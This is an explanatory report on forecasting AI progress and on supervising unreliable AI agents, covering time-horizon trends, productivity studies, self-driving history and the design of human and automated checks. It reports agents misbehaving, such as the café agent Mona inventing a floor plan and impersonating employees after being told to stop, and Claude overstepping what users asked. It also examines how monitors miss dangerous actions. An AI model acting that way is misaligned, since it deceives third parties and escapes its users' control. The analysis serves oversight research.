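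Forecasters also began to doubt that the trend could continue. Wiblin believed that more than two-thirds of the improvement in reasoning models came from giving them more time to think, which costs money every time someone uses them. The world didn't have enough chips to increase thinking time by the same proportion again. The AI Futures Project added one to two years to its forecasts because it had previously overlooked that research becomes harder as people make the easier discoveries.

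He recorded that account in January 2026, just as opinion was changing again. By July, Wiblin had shortened his own forecast by about a year:

| Fully automated AI research | His view in January 2026 | His view in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| In 2026 | – | Would be shocking |
| In 2027 | Would be shocking | Imaginable |
| In 2028 | Imaginable, with surprising breakthroughs | Plausible |
| In 2029 or 2030 | Plausible | – |

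Useful coding agents had arrived about a year earlier than he expected, and AI companies' revenue had grown much faster. He also became less worried about cost after Redwood Research analyzed METR's results and found that having an AI complete a task still cost about 3% as much as hiring a person, even as tasks got longer. The doubling of time horizons every four months didn't change his forecast, because he had already expected it.

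The one result that made him more cautious came from attempts to have AI run real businesses. Andon Labs put AI agents in charge of a café in Stockholm and a shop in San Francisco. The café's agent, Mona, hired two baristas, arranged the electricity and applied for outdoor seating, but made up the floor plan for the application. It ordered 120 eggs for a café with no way to cook them, and some days it failed to order food in time. In two months, the café's bank balance fell from $18,000 to $2,000. The shop's fell from $94,000 to $64,000, mostly because of rent.

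Many cafés run by people also fail, so losing money doesn't prove that an agent lacks a necessary ability. Wiblin considers it a partial success that the café could serve coffee at all. But Mona impersonated an employee while applying for an alcohol license and, after being told to stop, tried again under another employee's name. A human manager who did that would probably be fired even if the café were profitable.

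80,000 Hours' forecast, updated in October, has the 80% horizon growing from three hours in September 2026 to about a month in 2028, and to several years in 2029 or 2030. The forecast also uses revenue as an indirect measure of reliability, because companies are unlikely to keep paying for work they can't use. The leading AI companies' revenue has more than tripled each year since 2022 and is now about $100 billion a year. At that rate, it would reach $10 trillion around 2030, which 80,000 Hours thinks would require something close to general AI.

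The forecast puts about 40% on AI having transformative effects within the next few years, 30% on a slower path that gets there before 2036, and 30% on other outcomes, including much later dates. It is more open than most forecasts about how much depends on judgment, saying these numbers can "easily move around by 25 percentage points depending on the day."

Progress could take the slower path if the resources behind the trend run short. 80,000 Hours expects the supply of chips to grow more slowly from about 2029, so progress that used to take two years would take three to five. This makes the required level of reliability more important. In Ord's model, going from 50% to 99% success takes about two years if horizons double every four months. A forecaster who accepts 50% might expect general AI before the slowdown, while one who requires 99% might have to add one to three years to those two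 because of it.

### The same trend under different definitions

The main forecasts differ in what they predict as well as when:

| Forecast | What has to happen | Date or chance |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI beats top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 |
| thezvi, November 2026 | AI can replace all human AI researchers | Somewhat under 50% in 2027 |
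| 80,000 Hours, October 2026 | AI does almost all cognitive tasks better than people | Over 50% by 2035 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | One system passes four tests, including robotics | Median of October 2032 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, June 2026 | AI beats the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | Median of 2050, if before 2100 |

We can see how much the definition of general AI matters by applying three definitions to the same trend, starting from an 80% horizon of three hours in September 2026. The most lenient requires AI to complete month-long software tasks like METR's 80% of the time. A stricter one requires the same success rate on a company's real research tasks, where Naam estimates horizons are 33 times shorter. The strictest also raises the success rate to 99%, which takes another 4.5 doublings of the horizon in Ord's model.

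| What AI must do | Doublings | At 4 months each | At 7 months each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Month-long test tasks, 80% success | 5.8 | 2028 | 2030 |
| Month-long real tasks, 80% success | 10.8 | 2030 | 2033 |
| Month-long real tasks, 99% success | 15.3 | 2031 | 2035 |

Two people who agree that horizons double every four months can still differ by about three years because one uses a stricter definition. Disagreement about the doubling time can produce a gap of almost four years, even when both people use the strictest definition. A new measurement would provide evidence only on the disagreement about doubling time.

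Even with the strictest definition and the slower doubling time, the trend reaches general AI in 2035, 15 years before the Forecasting Research Institute's median. With that definition, it would reach general AI in 2050 only if horizons doubled as slowly as about every 18 months. A forecaster who expects general AI that late must think that the trend will slow a lot, or that it doesn't apply to much of the work people do. OpenAI's research tasks give the second view some support, because the 80% horizon on them hardly grew between March and autumn 2026. If that horizon stays at 16 minutes, it can't be extrapolated to a date for general AI.

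Wiblin thinks one of the most important open questions is whether AI's performance on messy work is catching up with its performance on clean tasks or falling further behind. Existing tests can't settle this, because nobody has found a good way to measure both kinds of work on the same scale. If Andon Labs' shops began to make a profit and compete with shops run by people, he would take that as a big sign that general AI was close.

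## Which indicator has predicted better so far?

Capability trends have predicted later test results better than most experts have, and when they were wrong, they usually predicted slower progress than occurred. They have predicted less accurately how much companies would gain from AI agents, with errors in both directions. AI companies' sales grew faster than almost anyone forecast, but their customers' finished software and profits grew much less than one might expect from the test scores.

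### Forecasting what models can do

In March 2025 METR estimated that time horizons double about every seven months. That makes a clean test, because later models weren't in the data. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released that February, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes. Extending its horizon at two different rates gives:

| Model | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 4 months | METR's measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
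| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 1 h 40 min | 2 h 30 min | 2 h 17 min |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 2 h 24 min | 4 h 40 min | 4 h 49 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 3 h | 7 h | about 12 h |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | 6 h | 23 h | about a working week |

METR's trend gave a fairly close prediction for GPT-5, but its prediction was half the actual value by November and about a seventh of it for Astra. That is still much better than assuming no progress, which would have been wrong by a factor of about 40. A doubling time of four months fits better, but anyone who picks that rate now is using the results it is supposed to predict.

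Experts asked for their own judgment have mostly done worse. In 2022, 169 domain experts and superforecasters took part in a forecasting tournament, and 38 of its 172 questions now have answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that, on four AI questions, the experts gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 24.6% and the superforecasters gave them 9.7%. One of those outcomes was a gold-medal performance by AI at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025, which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance.

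Over all 38 questions, which also covered subjects such as weapons and energy, individual forecasters did no better than either a formula that extended the current trend or one that assumed nothing would change. The result therefore doesn't favor trends in particular. Many of the questions were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly.

The institute's newer panel seems to be making the same mistake about AI. Late in 2025, its median expert expected the best score on a set of hard programming problems to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* concludes that the median expert is "substantially underestimating" progress. But a reader pointed out that the set had only 15 problems. Earlier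 models had together solved three and GPT-5.2 solved five, so much of the surprise comes from two more problems.

The panel's forecast of time horizons is better evidence. When the Forecasting Research Institute began a survey on 20 April 2026, the longest 80% horizon was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5. A seven-month doubling time would give almost exactly those values, though the panelists may not have calculated them that way. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR published a horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview.

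People who follow AI closely did better over a single year. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares the median predictions of 421 people, recruited mainly through social media and a newsletter about AI, with the results at the end of 2025:

| Test | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Research-level mathematics (FrontierMath) | 40% | 40.7% |
| Simple computer tasks (OSWorld) | 60% | 72.6% |
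| Cybersecurity competitions (Cybench) | 62% | 82% |
| Repairing software (SWE-bench Verified) | 88% | 80.9% |

Epoch suspects that the forecasters were wrong about Cybench partly because many of them didn't extrapolate the existing trend. On SWE-bench, models scored lower than they forecast, possibly because the test was flawed. OpenAI audited the problems that models often failed and in February 2026 reported faulty grading in at least 59.4% of them, or about 16% of the whole benchmark. Even a very capable model would have struggled to reach 88% without having seen the answers.

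Among these forecasters, those who expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030 were about as accurate on the survey as those who expected it later. We therefore can't use their accuracy over one year to decide which group to believe about the next ten years.

### How AI 2027 has fared

The scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, made enough dated predictions to be graded as a whole. The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario, compared actual progress on each prediction with the scenario's pace. Its report, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), estimates that overall progress in 2025 was about 65% as fast as the scenario predicted.

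The predictions differed greatly in accuracy. OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the $18 billion the scenario predicted. The best score on SWE-bench Verified was predicted to rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025 but reached only 74.5%. The 80% time horizon grew at 1.04 times the pace of the forecasters' central projection, but only 0.66 times the pace of the curve they had originally published, which contained an error.

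In August 2026 the AI Futures Project graded the scenario again and found progress at 70 to 90% of the predicted pace, with Kokotajlo settling on about 75%. Some of this improvement comes from a change in method: the group had removed older predictions from the calculation, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores, where SWE-bench had fallen far short.

The group's biggest error was about public attention to AI, which hasn't risen in the survey it used. The forecast of how much AI would speed up AI research also got a low grade. In a reply on Second Thoughts, the group gives a pace of 17% for this forecast, but says this is mostly because it now thinks it overestimated how much AI was already helping in early 2025. The grade therefore only partly reflects progress since then.

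All these grades are self-assessments. An outside review, *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025), was more favorable and judged that reality was only about a month behind the predictions by the end of September 2025. A reader replied that a month is a lot when the predictions were only four months old, since it means progress was 20 to 25% slower than projected. The predictions the review graded were also the easiest to check.

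The scenario's broad direction has held up well, and a pace of 75% is a good result for such a detailed story, but it would be a mistake to treat that pace as constant. The group's 2025 model predicted a superhuman coder in December 2028. Lifland wrote in August that he was glad he had distrusted the model and chosen 2030 instead. By November he expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. If his November forecast is right, the model's date was too late, although he had thought it too early.

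### When trends mislead

A trend can also fail because it measures the wrong thing. In 2020 the researcher Ajeya Cotra forecast transformative AI from trends in computing power and AI software efficiency. A retrospective quoted by a reader of *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* credits her with more or less predicting the boom in data centers. But she assumed that software would become 30% more efficient each year, and the retrospective puts the actual figure at 200%. She based the 30% figure mainly on an old image recognition task, on which most of the easy improvements had already been made.

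That error compounds each year. Over five years, 30% annual growth multiplies efficiency by 3.7, while 200% multiplies it by 243, so a forecaster who is right about every other trend can still be off by many years.

Sceptics have done better against bold claims than against measured trends. *2025 in AI predictions* grades as mostly false Elon Musk's prediction that AI would probably be smarter than any single human in 2025. It also records Marcus's prediction that no system would complete more than four of his ten tasks with Brundage by the end of 2025. Nine months after that date, Marcus credited Astra with only one or two of the tasks, so he was right by his own count.

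### What happened when agents went to work

In January 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in his blog post *Reflections* that the first AI agents might "join the workforce" that year and materially change what companies produce. *AI 2027* was more cautious, predicting that in 2025 personal assistants would struggle to find widespread use and agents would be "impressive in theory (and in cherry-picked examples), but in practice unreliable". The AI Futures Project later judged this broadly accurate, though coding agents may have been slightly more reliable than expected. Some of the best-known believers in the capability trend therefore used unreliability to predict slow adoption.

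The best measurements of what followed come from programming. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) follows a software company whose chief technology officer asked engineers in June 2025 to double their output within a year. The officer measured output in merged pull requests, which are changes that a programmer submits and the company accepts. Engineers could use commercial AI tools without a spending limit, so the researchers consider the results an upper bound and not typical of the industry.

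The researchers had records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. They compared each developer's output before and after starting to use AI, relative to colleagues whose use of AI didn't change in the same months. How much AI seems to have helped depends on the comparison:

| Comparison | Pull requests per developer |
|---|---|
| April 2026 against early 2025 | 2.09 times as many |
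| The same developers before and after AI | 1.72 times |
| The same, also allowing for changes that affected everyone in a given month | 1.46 times |
| Against only those who had not yet started using AI | 1.14 to 1.18 times, possibly by chance |

He and colleagues prefer the figure of 1.46. The last row includes everyone's early months with the tools, when the gain was small, so it probably understates the later effect. Output rose by about 12% when a developer first used AI, and most of the remaining gain came with continued use. The company took ten months to double its output, and monthly spending on one of the tools rose from $42 to $856 per developer.

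The typical pull request became larger, so developers don't seem to have gamed the target by splitting up their work. But the load on each reviewer doubled, and the share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. The share with a written human comment fell from 39% to 21%, while automated review spread from about 19% to 84%. Developers did not undo a larger share of the changes afterwards, which is mildly reassuring, but that measure would miss many kinds of defect.

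More code doesn't necessarily mean more finished software. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) combined data on over 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub with records of their use of AI tools, then matched developers and tracked how their activity changed as the tools arrived. Commits, or saved changes to code, rose by 40% with tools that complete a line of code, 140% once interactive agents were added, and 180% with autonomous agents as well. Releases, the versions that developers make available to users, rose by only 30%.

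The gain shrinks at each stage between writing code and people using the software. IT Brew reports that interactive agents raised lines of code by 741%, pull requests by 65% and releases by 20%. In four app marketplaces, Demirer and colleagues found a moderate rise in new apps but no rise in total usage.

Demirer and colleagues attribute this to people's share of the work, which holds back the rest. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort, meaning that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. The standard formula shows how strong a limit this is. If A is the amount of AI work, H the amount of human work, and both matter equally, output is:

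output = (½A^−3 + ½H^−3)^(−1/3)

Suppose AI work and human work both start at 1. If AI work rises by 180%, to 2.8, and human work stays the same, output rises by 24%. Unlimited AI work would raise it by only 26%. Giving them equal weight is only an illustration, but the formula explains how a very large increase in code can produce a small increase in finished software.

Profits show even less change. McKinsey's survey *The state of AI in 2026*, published in August, found that 40% of companies with over $1 billion in revenue were expanding their use of agents, up from 27% a year earlier. The share of companies reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%. Both figures are self-reported, and the second doesn't measure the size of the effect, so it would have stayed the same even if those companies had doubled their gains.

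### Is unreliability the cause?

Much of the delay has causes other than unreliable agents. O'Reilly's *Coding Was Never a Bottleneck* lists product decisions, design reviews, compliance and release processes among the things that hold software back. Even a flawless programmer would have to wait for a company to decide what to build. The flat usage of apps has another obvious explanation, which is that people have limited time to use them.

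Code review and quality testing are different because they exist partly to catch mistakes. If agents made fewer mistakes, companies could check less. But the company He and colleagues studied was already checking less before it had strong evidence that this was safe. AI raised output by 44% in code repositories created since 2022 and by 12% in older ones, though the 12% estimate is uncertain. The gap could mean that agents fail more often on old code, or that older systems take longer to work with.

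None of the three studies measured how reliable the agents were, so none can show how much unreliability slowed companies down. He et al. tried to separate the effect of better models from that of practice, but couldn't. When they pretended that a model had come out in August 2025, a month without a release, they found an effect as large as those of the real releases.

Sales are the main evidence that unreliability didn't prevent use. Epoch's 421 forecasters, who were unusually optimistic about AI, expected the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach $16 billion by the end of 2025, but it reached $30.4 billion. The coding agent Claude Code was bringing in over $500 million a year by September 2025, two months before the release of the model that many programmers credit with making such agents dependable. Customers evidently found unreliable agents worth paying for,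 though revenue doesn't measure how much they benefited.

### The long wait for self-driving cars

Self-driving is the favorite example of people who expect a long delay between capability and dependable operation. The main events were:

| Year | Event |
|---|---|
| 1995 | A Carnegie Mellon car steers itself for 98% of a 2,800-mile trip across America, while researchers work the pedals |
| 2004 | No vehicle finishes a desert race organized by the American military research agency DARPA, and the best covers about 7 miles |
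| 2005 | Five vehicles finish DARPA's 132-mile course |
| 2009 | Google starts the project that becomes Waymo |
| 2015 | A blind man rides alone in a Google car on public roads in Austin |
| 2020 | Waymo opens a service without drivers to the public in the Phoenix area |
| 2023 | California allows paid driverless rides throughout San Francisco, then suspends Waymo's rival Cruise after one of its cars drags a pedestrian |
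| 2026 | Waymo reports over 400,000 rides a week in six American metropolitan areas |

In 1995, people still had to steer for about 50 miles, although a car steering itself 98% of the way sounded close to finished. Even after the solo ride in 2015, the public waited five years for a driverless service in one metropolitan area and about five more for services in several. Extrapolating from impressive demonstrations also produced badly wrong forecasts, such as Musk's prediction in April 2019 that over a million Tesla robotaxis would be on the road within about a year.

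Self-driving cars took longer to arrive partly because companies had to prove they were safe. Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated in *Driving to Safety* (2016) that the cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that they were at least as safe as American drivers. A company can therefore have a reliable car for years before it can prove that the car is reliable.

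Most office work can tolerate more mistakes than driving, since an error in a draft report takes a few minutes to fix, while one at a junction can kill. A coding agent can also run a test, see it fail and try again, but a collision can't be undone. Waymo had to equip cars, map cities and obtain permits for each new area, whereas a software company can give a better model to millions of users overnight. For these reasons, agents should spread faster than driverless cars did.

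The comparison is stronger for work that shares these features. An agent that prescribes medicine, transfers money or deletes files can do irreversible harm, and a hospital may want the kind of proof that regulators wanted from Waymo. The self-driving case is therefore a better guide to when agents will do those jobs than to when they will write most software.

The length of the wait also depends on which demonstration we count as capability. The first public service came 25 years after the 1995 demonstration, 15 years after the one in 2005, and five years after the one in 2015, so people can argue for a long or short delay by choosing where to start counting.

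### Do trends predict capability and reliability predict deployment?

This hypothesis fits much of the evidence. Trends predicted test results better than most experts did. *AI 2027* predicted the disappointing assistants of 2025 partly by taking unreliability into account. Driverless taxis arrived long after cars could drive themselves, once companies had made failures rare.

However, each indicator has also predicted poorly in some cases. Cotra extrapolated a trend in software efficiency and was wrong by a wide margin, and forecasters who expected SWE-bench scores to keep climbing were too optimistic. Deployment is a bigger problem for the hypothesis. Rabanser and colleagues found that overall reliability improved only slightly between 2024 and 2026, so if reliability alone controlled deployment, agents should have spread slowly over that period. But at the company He and colleagues studied,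 the share of pull requests that the company attributed to AI rose from almost none to about 90%.

The hypothesis works better if we separate supervised from unsupervised use. Tesla began selling Autopilot, which needs an attentive driver, in 2015, five years before Waymo's public driverless service. Programmers also adopted agents whose work they could test, correct or throw away. When a person catches the mistakes, an agent can be useful as soon as it succeeds often enough to save time, so the capability trend is a reasonable guide to its use. Companies that want to use agents without supervision have to wait until failures are rare or do little harm. This would also explain how AI companies' sales could rise sharply while releases and profits lagged, since customers were buying help for employees who still limited how fast the work got done.

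But this version was partly built from the cases it explains, so the fact that they fit it is only weak support. Self-driving became the standard example because it was slow. Few people cite translation as a warning about reliability, and Google adopted neural networks for its translation service in 2016, only about two years after researchers showed that the method worked. It is just as easy to choose how to measure the outcome afterwards. The trend looks like the better guide to deployment if we measure deployment by revenue, but reliability looks better if we use McKinsey's profit figures, although both are measures of AI's use at work.

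A proper test would start with a list of occupations chosen before anyone knows the results. Researchers would measure agents' time horizons and their success on repeated attempts at each occupation's typical tasks. A year later, they would record how much work companies had given to agents, with and without a person checking it. The hypothesis would pass if success on repeated attempts predicted the amount of unchecked work better than time horizons did, and fail otherwise.

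## What do the remaining failures mean for supervising agents?

An agent that often fails can still save its user time if checking the work is much quicker than doing it. Suppose a task takes a person 60 minutes and an agent gets it wrong 37.5% of the time, as GPT-6 Astra does on ShellBench. A reviewer spends 15 minutes on each result and catches every mistake, and a person redoes each failed task from the beginning. Each task then takes 15 + 0.375 × 60 = 37.5 minutes of human time on average, 22.5 fewer than without the agent. If the review takes 40 minutes, the average rises to 62.5 minutes, 2.5 more than without the agent.

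With T for the time the task takes a person, R for the review time and f for the failure rate:

time saved = (1 − f) × T − R

At this failure rate, delegating saves time only if the review takes less than 37.5 minutes. The review can take longer if failures are easy to repair. If the reviewer can fix a failed result in 10 minutes, for example by adding the file names missing from ShellBench's restaurant note, delegating saves about 16 minutes even with a 40-minute review.

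Programmers can often check an agent's work by running a test, while checking a legal argument may take nearly as long as writing one. This is probably one reason software engineering accounts for almost half of agents' actions through Anthropic's API, a figure reported in The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*.

With a better agent, most of the time a person still spends on each task goes to review. At a 5% failure rate, reviewing the work and occasionally redoing it takes an average of 18 minutes per task, 15 of them for the review. A manager who wants to save more time will be tempted to cut the review first.

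### Why rarer mistakes are harder to catch

Real reviewers miss some mistakes, and they may miss more of them when mistakes are rare. The catch rates in this table are illustrations:

| Agent's failure rate | Failures the reviewer catches | Tasks still wrong after review |
|---|---|---|
| 37.5% | 80% | 7.5% |
| 5% | 50% | 2.5% |
| 10% | 20% | 8% |

From the first row to the second, the agent's failure rate falls by a factor of 7.5, but the share of tasks that end up wrong falls only by a factor of three. The agent in the last row fails much less often than the one in the first, but slightly more of its mistakes remain after review because the reviewer catches almost none of them.

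Whether a review is worth the time depends on the loss from an uncaught mistake. If that loss is equivalent to L minutes of work and the reviewer catches a share d of the failures, the review is worthwhile when f × d × (L − T) is greater than R. For a 15-minute review, the loss must be more than 110 minutes in the first row and more than 11 hours in the second. A wrong dinner booking wouldn't justify a review in the second case, but a large duplicate payment might.

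The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the underlying problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Automation often leaves people to watch for faults, but they are bad at staying alert for long when faults are rare. They also lose the skills needed to take over because they no longer practice them. *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviewed later experiments and found that people monitor automated systems less closely when other tasks compete for their attention. Both experts and beginners did this, and practice alone didn't prevent it.

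A large experiment with a coding agent suggests that people can be very bad at supervising agents. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports on 1,053 paid testers who programmed with Claude Code, the company's coding agent, which asked their permission before running certain commands. Once in each session, the researchers replaced the text of a request with a clearly dangerous command that could not actually run. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and only about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests.

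Anthropic published these results to explain why it was replacing most permission requests with an automated check, so it had an interest in showing that people do badly. The testers also worked in a test environment, and someone whose own database was at risk might read more carefully. In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests. Most of those commands are presumably safe, so the approval rate alone doesn't prove carelessness. But the same users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents before starting work. They may read plans more carefully because a plan gives them a real decision to make, or the plans may be wrong more often.

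### When the expert agrees too easily

Many reviewers have to judge an argument instead of a command. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin tested how much an agent influences such judgments. They asked 50 analysts to use Claude Code to estimate the benefits of a fictional advice program for farms, then recommend whether to expand it. Each analyst had to choose between two defensible methods at four points, such as when deciding how to measure productivity. A coin flip decided which method the agent would favor, and the analysts didn't know this. The agent had to argue honestly, without distorting the data.

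The analysts chose the agent's favored method 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if the agent had no influence. Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților* reports that analysts switched 60% of the time when the agent argued against a preference they had already expressed, compared with 6% when it agreed. When asked afterwards to justify their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, but only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer.

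Both methods were reasonable and the researchers had deliberately given the agent a strong preference, so following it wasn't a mistake. The agent also had a weaker effect on the final recommendation. Mediafax reports that 54% of analysts recommended expanding the program to all farms when the agent favored this, compared with 36% when it didn't. The study is small and comes from Anthropic. According to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), the researchers registered their analysis plan only after 17 participants had started.

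The agent may well have improved the analysts' work overall. Three of the 50 analysts who used it made serious errors of method, compared with six of the 11 who worked without it. The agent users were also faster, with a median time of 65 minutes against 90. But the analysts who worked without the agent had chosen to do so and had less experience on average, so we can't tell from this comparison how much the agent helped.

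The results still matter for a company that relies on an expert's signature. An expert who has worked with an agent for an hour has probably accepted some of its choices already, so the final approval isn't an independent check. Asking experts to state their own view first may help a little, but in this trial most of them gave up that view when the agent disagreed. A second expert who hasn't seen the agent's arguments would be a better check.

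People also follow wrong suggestions. TecnoAndroid's *Studio Anthropic* describes five experiments in which Walter Quattrociocchi, Chiara Marcoccia and Valerio Capraro gave 3,132 people difficult questions along with deliberately wrong AI suggestions. Participants could say they didn't know, but did so far less often when they had a suggestion. Their accuracy fell to about a third of what it was without AI, while their confidence nearly doubled. Paying them for right answers and penalizing wrong ones reduced the effect only slightly. Because every suggestion was wrong, the experiments don't show whether people would be better or worse off with an AI that is usually right.

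A reviewer's main advantage is often knowledge that the agent lacks, such as a customer's history or a patient's symptoms. *Does AI Crowd Out Context?*, a study of radiologists reading chest X-rays, suggests that AI advice can weaken this advantage. Without AI, the patient's history improved readings most when it was most informative. When the radiologists also saw the AI's predictions, that relationship reversed. Giving reviewers more context may therefore not help much if they see the agent's answer at the same time.

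### How people supervise agents in practice

Experienced users give Claude Code more freedom but also interrupt it more often, according to a study of millions of interactions that Anthropic published in February 2026 and The Decoder reported on. New users let it approve all its own actions in about 20% of sessions and interrupted it in 5% of work steps. Among people who had used it about 750 times, those figures were over 40% and about 9%. Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, in which people approve less in advance and step in more when something looks wrong. But people who stay for 750 sessions may have trusted the agent more from the start.

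People oversaw about 87% of simple tasks but only 67% of complex ones, such as writing a compiler, according to TechRadar's *Anthropic claims half of its agent tool calls*. A cautious manager would want the opposite, though complex tasks have more steps, and approving each one soon becomes impractical. Claude partly made up for the difference by asking about twice as many questions on the most complex tasks as on simple ones.

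In August, Anthropic began making automated review the default for many users. A second model checks actions that could do serious damage, and if it blocks one, Claude looks for another way to proceed. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that Claude works nine times as long between interruptions as it did under the previous default.

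The automated check caught 89% of the dangerous commands from the testers' experiment. As the programmer Simon Willison points out, it would have let the other 11% through. But many users had already stopped reviewing every command, and a quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission requests. For those users, even an imperfect check is a clear improvement.

The evidence from real use is less conclusive. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with automated review. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work. The harm ratings also came from a model.

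### Can an AI catch the failures?

The easiest way to choose which results to review would be to use the agent's own confidence, if it predicted failures. Suppose an agent fails 5% of its tasks and a person checks the 10% it is least confident about. If those tasks include 80% of its failures, the person finds a mistake in four of every ten results. Reviewing this way takes a tenth of the time needed to check everything, and mistakes are common enough for the reviewer to stay alert. If the agent's confidence is unrelated to its failures, the person finds one mistake in every 20 results, and 90% of the failures go unchecked.

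Today's agents can be closer to the second case, since Rabanser and colleagues found that an agent's confidence on open-ended tasks is often a poor guide to whether it succeeded. Agents also sometimes guess when they should ask. Playtech's *O singură propoziție a schimbat comportamentul Claude Code* describes the study *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, which gave three coding agents 2,208 requests that left out important details. The agents broke at least one of the task's limits in 56 to 68% of runs. Warnings about the possible consequences didn't make them much more likely to stop when it was unclear what they should change.

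A second model helps only to the extent that it makes different mistakes from the first. Suppose two models each miss 20% of the failures they review. If their mistakes are independent, only 4% of failures get past both. If the second model misses 60% of the failures that the first one missed, 12% get past both. If they miss the same ones, 20% still get past both.

Language models tend to make the same mistakes. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel et al., 2025) measured how similar models' mistakes are after allowing for their accuracy. More capable models made more similar mistakes, and models acting as judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) found that on one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same answer 60% of the time. With four options, wrong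 answers picked at random would match only a third of the time. Errors were highly correlated among the most accurate models even when they came from different companies, so using another company's model to check an agent doesn't solve the problem.

People and models can miss the same things too. In the permission experiment, testers refused only six (5%) of the 116 dangerous commands that the automated check missed, compared with 15% of those it caught. Using both would have stopped 89.6% of the dangerous commands, barely more than the 89.0% the check stopped alone. A more attentive reviewer would catch more, but some commands were evidently hard for both to recognize as dangerous.

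A checker can be more independent if it works from different information than the agent does. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a checking model that sees what the user asked for and what the agent is trying to do, but not the agent's explanations, which might persuade it to approve a bad action. Giving it those explanations, along with the output of the agent's tools, made it worse at catching actions that went too far.

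Even so, the checker missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. With so few cases, the true rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the checker had recognized that the action was dangerous but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. A request to "clean up the PR", for example, doesn't clearly include permission to overwrite the project's history. A stronger model might make the same mistake if the user's wishes aren't in the conversation.

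### Matching the check to the failure

Different failures need different kinds of supervision:

| Problem | Response | When it doesn't work |
|---|---|---|
| The agent fails on some runs | Run it again and keep a result that passes a check | The work has effects that nobody can undo |
| The agent fails every time | Use a test to find these tasks, then give them to an expert | Nobody knows what a correct result looks like |
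| The request is unclear | Approve a plan before work starts | The plan leaves out the important detail |
| The action is irreversible | Ask for approval just before it, and keep backups | The reviewer gets too many requests |
| The agent exceeds its authority | Limit its access | The job requires broad access |

Running an agent several times can reveal some failures even without a test. If three runs give three different answers to a question with one right answer, at least two must be wrong. Agreement is weaker evidence that the answer is right. On ShellBench, in about a third of the tasks where Astra's three attempts had the same outcome, all three failed. The wrong results would often have differed from one another, so comparing them would have exposed some of these failures, but an agent that misreads a request the same way each time will look consistent.

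Taking a majority vote has the same weakness. If an agent has an 80% chance of making the right yes-or-no decision, independently on each run, a majority of three runs is right 90% of the time. If its chance is only 40%, voting lowers it to 35%. Repetition is also a bad idea for work that has immediate effects, since an agent run three times to make one payment may pay three times.

An agent's repeatable failures may be easier to manage once its owner has identified them. Princeton University's *Response to Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), written by Rabanser and colleagues for the American standards agency NIST, argues that an agent that fails on a fixed, identifiable set of tasks is preferable to one that fails unpredictably at the same rate. This is right for an agent that works alone, but not when a quick test can identify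 good work and the agent can try again.

Experts are most useful for finding repeatable failures that no test covers. In Mollick's trial, it took someone who cared about literature to notice that Fable's website was joyless. Experts are more likely to learn which kinds of work the agent consistently gets wrong if they start by checking a varied sample thoroughly than if they look quickly at every result.

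Requests for approval work best when they are rare. Anthropic says Claude Code's automated mode lets the agent read files and edit those in its own project without a check, because the user can review the edits later. The mode checks commands and actions outside the project before they run. A company could apply the same principle to office work by letting an agent draft letters freely but requiring a person to approve each one before it is sent. The reviewer would get fewer requests, each about a decision that matters.

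### Should required reliability rise with autonomy?

Rabanser and colleagues recommend requiring agents to be more reliable the more they do without supervision. Moderate reliability may be enough when a person approves the work before it takes effect, but when nobody checks it, each failure directly affects a customer or a database. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time and fails unpredictably the rest might therefore be useful as an assistant but unacceptable without supervision.

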